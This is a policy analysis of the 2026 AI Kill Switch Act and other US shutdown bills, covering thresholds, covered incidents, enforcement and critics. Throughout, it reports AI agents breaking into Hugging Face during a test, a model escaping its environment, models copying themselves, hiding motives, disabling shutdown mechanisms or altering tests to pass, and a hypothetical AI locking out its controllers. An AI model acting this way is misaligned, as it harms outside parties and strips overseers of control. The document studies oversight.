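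The pauses are much weaker evidence of what would happen if a government ordered a developer to stop against its will. OpenAI and Anthropic had just learned that their models had attacked outsiders, so a short pause protected their reputations as well as the public. The companies decided themselves which work counted as risky and when to restart it, and they continued the rest. A company facing an order might dispute the danger, describe a run as lower-risk research or be slow to list every copy. Officials would have to find the runs, confirm that they had stopped and decide whether the repairs were good enough. Nobody outside the two companies did all of that in 2026.

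## The AI Kill Switch Act and the other shutdown bills of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic chose when to pause, what to stop and when to start again. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security make some of those choices. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It would require the largest AI companies to maintain the ability to shut down their systems, and to do so if the Secretary orders it. It would place no duty on a company that only rents out computing clusters, and it would not require anyone to screen customers.

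### Which companies and systems

An AI system is "covered technology" if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at prevailing American cloud prices. There is no separate threshold in operations, so the amount of computing that qualifies a system depends on those prices. At $1.44 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, the threshold is about 10^26 operations, but at $3 an hour it falls to about 5 × 10^25.

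The Secretary would determine the price, which improves on SB 1047, where a model's legal status depended partly on the developer's own estimate. But "developing" a system could include the experiments before the final training run. Egan and Heim estimate that these bring a project's total compute to two to four times that of the final run, so the bill might cover considerably smaller models than the $100 million figure suggests.

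A company is a "covered entity" if it meets three conditions:

1. It operates covered technology, or a system that incorporates it.
2. It makes the technology available to third parties through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
3. Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The third condition may exempt new models at first. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, so the model earned nothing in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* describes the $500 million as revenue from a model. On that reading, Anthropic would have had no duties for Fable 5 until January 2027 at the earliest. If "the technology" means a company's whole line of models, the duties would apply from the first day. The drafters probably intended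 the second reading, since people know least about how a model behaves when it is new, but the text is ambiguous.

Lieu's office says the bill imposes a duty on developers, but the definition does not mention them. A cloud company that hosts another company's model and sells access to it could meet all three conditions. Amazon sells access to Claude through its cloud business, so the bill might cover Amazon in that role. It would not cover Oracle for supplying computing capacity at the Abilene site, where OpenAI runs its own models.

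The bill also leaves out companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use, and well-funded laboratories that have not yet sold anything. A developer that publishes its weights and offers no hosted service would have no duties either. The Secretary could change some of this, because the bill requires a rule updating both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after. The rule must take account of the burden on small businesses, the national security risks and the way companies release their weights. It is unclear how far the Secretary could depart from the bill's figures. Ninety days is very little time, given that the Commerce Department had not finished its 2024 rule for cloud providers after a year.

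### What a company would have to be able to stop

Another rule, also due within 90 days, would require each covered company to keep the technical ability to:

- stop inference
- end users' access
- suspend accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the Secretary considers a risk
- shut down the technology.

This list does not mention training. The Secretary could argue that shutting down a system includes ending its training, since H.R. 9917 does not define "shut down". But a company would point out that SB 1047 named training explicitly.

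The omission matters more for pre-training than for reinforcement learning, which needs inference and so would stop with it. A company could stop all inference and still continue pre-training, the largest stage of building its next model.

When writing the rule, the Secretary must consider, but need not require, a graduated approach in which the response matches the severity of the risk. A company might first slow the system's output, limit its compute or disable one capability. It might also move customers to a backup or an earlier version of the model, which would let a hospital or power company keep working during a shutdown.

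The bill does not require anyone to test the shutdown capability before an emergency. SB 1047 had the same weakness, and TechSpot's report that OpenAI's kill switch failed in September shows why testing matters. The Secretary would have 180 days to publish voluntary shutdown standards, so companies could have to build the capability three months before the government advised them how to do it.

The bill also doesn't require the switch to be out of the model's reach. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable a shutdown mechanism. H.R. 9917 treats some of this behaviour as grounds for an order, but carrying out the order would then depend on the mechanism the model had attacked. The rule could require a separate management network or a manual circuit breaker, either of which would be safer.

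### When the Secretary could give an order

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

1. Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down the system, or interference with it.
2. Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
3. Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
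4. A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill gives examples of the fourth kind, such as a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights without permission. But the general definition is much broader. A coding agent that alters a customer's test so that its own faulty program passes has arguably pursued an unintended goal. In such a case, the main limit on the Secretary would be that the order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

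All four kinds exclude anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and the bill requires it to take place in a controlled environment. The bill does not define "other structured testing".

The definition of an incident also leaves out some of what the sponsors say the bill responds to. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face attack, the June order against Anthropic, and future models with "insufficient guardrails". Weak guardrails are not a covered incident. Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak by testing the model, and nobody has shown that it caused 10 deaths or $100 million of damage. On a plain reading, Homeland Security could not have used H.R. 9917 to take Fable 5 offline.

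Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the bill, likewise says it would let the government act on a credible risk of catastrophe. Under the bill's text, a credible risk justifies only the graduated measures that the Secretary must consider in the rule, while an emergency order requires an incident. That requirement is less strict than it sounds, because a system that hid its actions from a monitor would meet it, and this could happen long before the system hurt anyone.

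### Carrying out and checking an order

The Secretary would act through the Director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is part of Homeland Security, and would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom could veto the order. The company would carry out the order itself. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that officials would have no shutdown button and no direct access to a company's servers.

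The order "may include" any of the four actions that a company must remain able to take. That wording seems to allow other actions too, so the Secretary could perhaps order a company to stop training. The company would have had no duty to prepare for such an order, so it could be slow to obey.

After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied. The Secretary would have to verify compliance through an audit, operating data, an inspection or another forensic review. OpenAI missed one copy of a model for six days during its summer shutdown, which nobody outside OpenAI verified, so the verification duty could be one of the most valuable parts of the bill.

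Inspectors would still need to know which machines a company was using. Officials could subpoena cloud providers' billing records, which could show this, because the bill's subpoena power is not limited to covered companies. But the bill does not require providers to keep such records or to find out who is behind an account. A company that rented machines through a subsidiary could leave them off its list, and the provider might not know that the subsidiary belonged to that company.

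The bill gives companies 15 days to report a covered incident after learning of it. California's SB 53 requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. An emergency power that depends on reports should have a deadline close to 24 hours, since agents needed only about two days for their attack on Hugging Face. The information companies submit would be exempt from freedom of information laws, so the public might not learn about an incident from these reports.

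### Appeals, fines and a 30-day excuse

A company would have 48 hours after an order to ask the Secretary to reconsider it, but would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Unlike California's November plan, the bill does not give orders an expiry date or require the Secretary to lift them once the danger has passed.

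Fines could reach $2 million a day for violating the shutdown rules and $20 million a day for defying an order. The higher fine comes to $7.3 billion a year, which might not by itself persuade a company to stop if its model earned more than that. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a court order would be harder to treat as a business expense.

Subsection (e) could undermine these penalties. It excuses a violation caused by a "technical defect" if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. If the Secretary orders a shutdown and the switch fails because of a software error, a literal reading would clear the company as long as it repairs the switch within 30 days, even if the model keeps running until then. The drafters probably meant to forgive small paperwork mistakes. They should exclude emergency orders from this subsection, because defects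 in a switch are most likely to appear the first time someone uses it in a real emergency.

### The Hugging Face attack under the bill

The bill fits the Hugging Face attack poorly. The copy on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI told the public what had happened, so the drafters could not have written that text with the attack in mind.

OpenAI would almost certainly be a covered company because of the products it sells. Whether the bill would have covered the models involved is less clear, since the one mainly responsible was an unreleased research model. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) also names GPT-5.6 Sol, part of a model family that OpenAI had begun releasing to selected partners in June. If all three conditions must hold for the same system, the research model falls outside the bill because OpenAI did not offer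 it to anyone. But the definition of covered technology depends only on the cost of compute, so if OpenAI's other products brought the company under the bill, its duties could extend to any of its models whose compute cost enough, released or not.

The testing exemption is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a structured test of hacking ability. Homeland Security could argue that this was not red-teaming, because the environment was no longer controlled once the agents had reached the internet, and that a break-in at another company falls outside the test even if it began during the test. OpenAI could answer that the evaluation was still running and that "other structured testing" does not require a controlled environment. OpenAI's reading seems to fit the wording better, though Homeland Security's seems closer to its purpose. Congress could settle this by ending the exemption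 as soon as a system affects anything outside the test environment.

Even with that change, an order would have come too late to stop the attack, which had ended a week before OpenAI connected it to its own runs. OpenAI was already shutting those runs down by then, but an order could have made the shutdown more complete, because officials would have had to verify it.

The bill would apply more easily to the escape of 20 September, because the model was being trained, not tested. Reaching an outside chatbot from a restricted environment could count as pursuing an unintended goal. It would still be unclear whether the bill covers an unreleased model.

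Colgan and colleagues' example of a hacking agent in a shared data centre shows a different gap. The mid-sized firm that runs the agent would probably earn far less than $500 million from it, so the Secretary could not give the firm an order. An order to the original developer would not help, because the developer does not control the fine-tuned copy. The data-centre operator could switch off the machines, but the bill does not require it to do so or protect it from a lawsuit if it does.

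### The other bills in Congress

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a simpler duty in his AI Emergency Button Act. Anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States would have to build in a kill switch, and the company would decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

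Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. H.R. 9917's thresholds would exclude almost every company that makes such software, which partly answers his question. The software might still stop working if it relied on a frontier model that the government shut down, which is a good reason to require backups. Paul also proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks. Kennedy refused because he expected another study to cause further delay. He admits that his bill is imperfect but argues that lawmakers would otherwise never act, according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*.

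Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish standards and best practices for securing AI agents. Despite its name, the bill contains no kill switch. Common Dreams describes the standards as voluntary. They might help companies prevent escapes, and a later law could make them compulsory.

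The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further than the other three. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, describes a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and a pause on advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules. The bill is the only one of the four aimed mainly at development, and its restrictions would not depend on an incident happening first.

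| Bill | Who would hold the switch | What would stop | What would trigger a stop | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The company, under orders from Homeland Security if necessary | Inference and users' access | A covered incident, for a government order | Introduced 23 July |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | Its own AI system | The company's decision | Blocked in the Senate 16 September |
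| Stop Rogue AI Act | Nobody | Nothing | Nothing | Announced for introduction 3 September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, then a federal regulator | Advanced AI development | The law itself | Announced 3 September |

None of these bills appears to have become law by December 2026. In August, Lieu called on Congress to pass his bill before the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). But Stanciuc reported in mid-September that Congress had no timetable for voting on AI legislation and that senators in both parties expected none of it to move (*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026). Kennedy told Fox News that his Republican colleagues had "no appetite" for it (*Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’*, 2026). This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and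 sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

### The case for a federal power

Lieu argues that AI has moved from answering questions to taking actions, and that the government needs clear authority and a clear process for shutting down a dangerous system. The June order supports his second point. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's view that the government already has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it. H.R. 9917 would at least define an incident, require a proportionate response and set deadlines for an appeal. It would also apply to a system as a whole, so a company would not have to work out which of its users were foreign.

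The bill would not repeal the export powers that Commerce used in June. An administration that could not show a covered incident had occurred could still send another private letter under export law. Congress would have to limit those powers as well to make the bill's process the normal one.

Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, another supporting group, makes a commercial argument. He says that brakes let cars go faster, and that companies that can stop their agents will be able to sell them for more demanding work. This is plausible, and OpenAI built Control Room without a law requiring it. But if customers already reward companies for having a good switch, the duty would cost companies little, and Beall's argument doesn't show that it is necessary. The stronger reason for a duty is that a company may hesitate to use its switch when stopping is expensive.

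The idea is popular with voters. Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut down powerful systems. When an interviewer asked President Trump in April about safeguards or a kill switch, he said "there should be," according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). The bills differ on who should control the switch.

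### Adam Thierer's objections

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes the bill in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He doubts that the government could use it quickly enough to stop a cyberattack, and the July timeline supports his doubt. The article also reports concerns that the bill is a hasty reaction to a single incident, but the date on Lieu's copy is good evidence against that.

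OpenAI had told the agents to exploit software in a test, but nobody had told them to break into Hugging Face. Thierer's description of the attack as a system doing what someone had directed it to do is therefore only partly true. An agent can still do serious harm when it pursues an assigned goal in a way nobody intended.

He also warns of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's minimum and stop competing to do better. TD Bank's compliance programme, which looked adequate only on paper, partly supports this concern. But a minimum holds back only companies that would otherwise exceed it, and OpenAI's failed switch suggests that a leading developer did not always do so. Regular tests would answer much of this objection, because companies would have to show that their switches worked.

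Thierer's comparison with drones is less convincing. He argues that years of approvals and paperwork held back American drone companies while China's took over the market, but H.R. 9917 would not require approval before a company releases a model. Its main cost would come from an actual shutdown and from customers' fear of one. He is right that American law does not govern Chinese systems. The bill has no nationality test, so a Chinese company that met the thresholds would have the same duties on paper. But American officials would struggle to inspect its machines or collect a fine.

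His most serious concern is misuse. Congress considered an "internet kill switch" for emergencies in 2010 and abandoned it, partly because of the threat to free speech. H.R. 9917 is narrower, since an order applies to one company after a specified kind of incident. But it requires companies to be able to suspend accounts that the Secretary identifies as likely to break the law or the service's own terms. An official could try to use this requirement against critics who rely on an AI service for their work. Congress could remove the reference to terms of service without making a dangerous system harder to stop.

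### Who should decide

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) objects that lawmakers have left three matters "dangerously unclear": who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. H.R. 9917 is fairly clear about who would use it. The bill is vaguer about what would be shut off, because it does not define a shutdown or mention training. The hardest question is when a shutdown would be justified, since almost any unintended goal might count as an incident, while a dangerous capability that nobody has yet used does not.

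Kennedy would leave the decision to the company, which understands its system best and can act within minutes. But the company also has the most to lose from a shutdown, and it can misjudge a warning, as OpenAI did when its staff let the ExploitGym run continue in June. A cabinet secretary would not share that financial interest, but would know less about the system and could have political reasons to act or to wait. California's plan lets the company act first and the state step in if the company fails. H.R. 9917 does not require the Secretary to wait for the company, which saves time but makes an unnecessary order more likely.

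A narrower trigger would also reduce the risk of misuse. Congress could, for example, let the Secretary order a short pause on limited evidence but require a judge's approval to extend it beyond a few days. Mistakenly pausing a cluster for a week would still be expensive for the company and its customers, but a court would examine the evidence before the order became indefinite.

The switch needs protection, whoever decides when to use it. Marlin, a critic quoted by Computer Weekly, warns that criminals might steal it, hold it for ransom or fake a government order. The bill would not create one central switch to steal, since companies would keep control of their own systems. A forged order is a more realistic danger, and the bill does not specify how a company should confirm that an order is genuine. Homeland Security could solve this fairly easily by agreeing on contacts and authentication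 codes with each company in advance.

Marlin also points out that stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done, such as leaving a backdoor in someone else's network. The order to preserve records would help investigators find such damage, but the victims would have to repair it separately.

The Washington Examiner article against the bill describes a hypothetical AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its controllers. In that case the developer could not obey an order. The company running the data centre might still be able to disconnect the machines by hand, but under H.R. 9917 the Secretary could order it to do so only if it was also a covered company.
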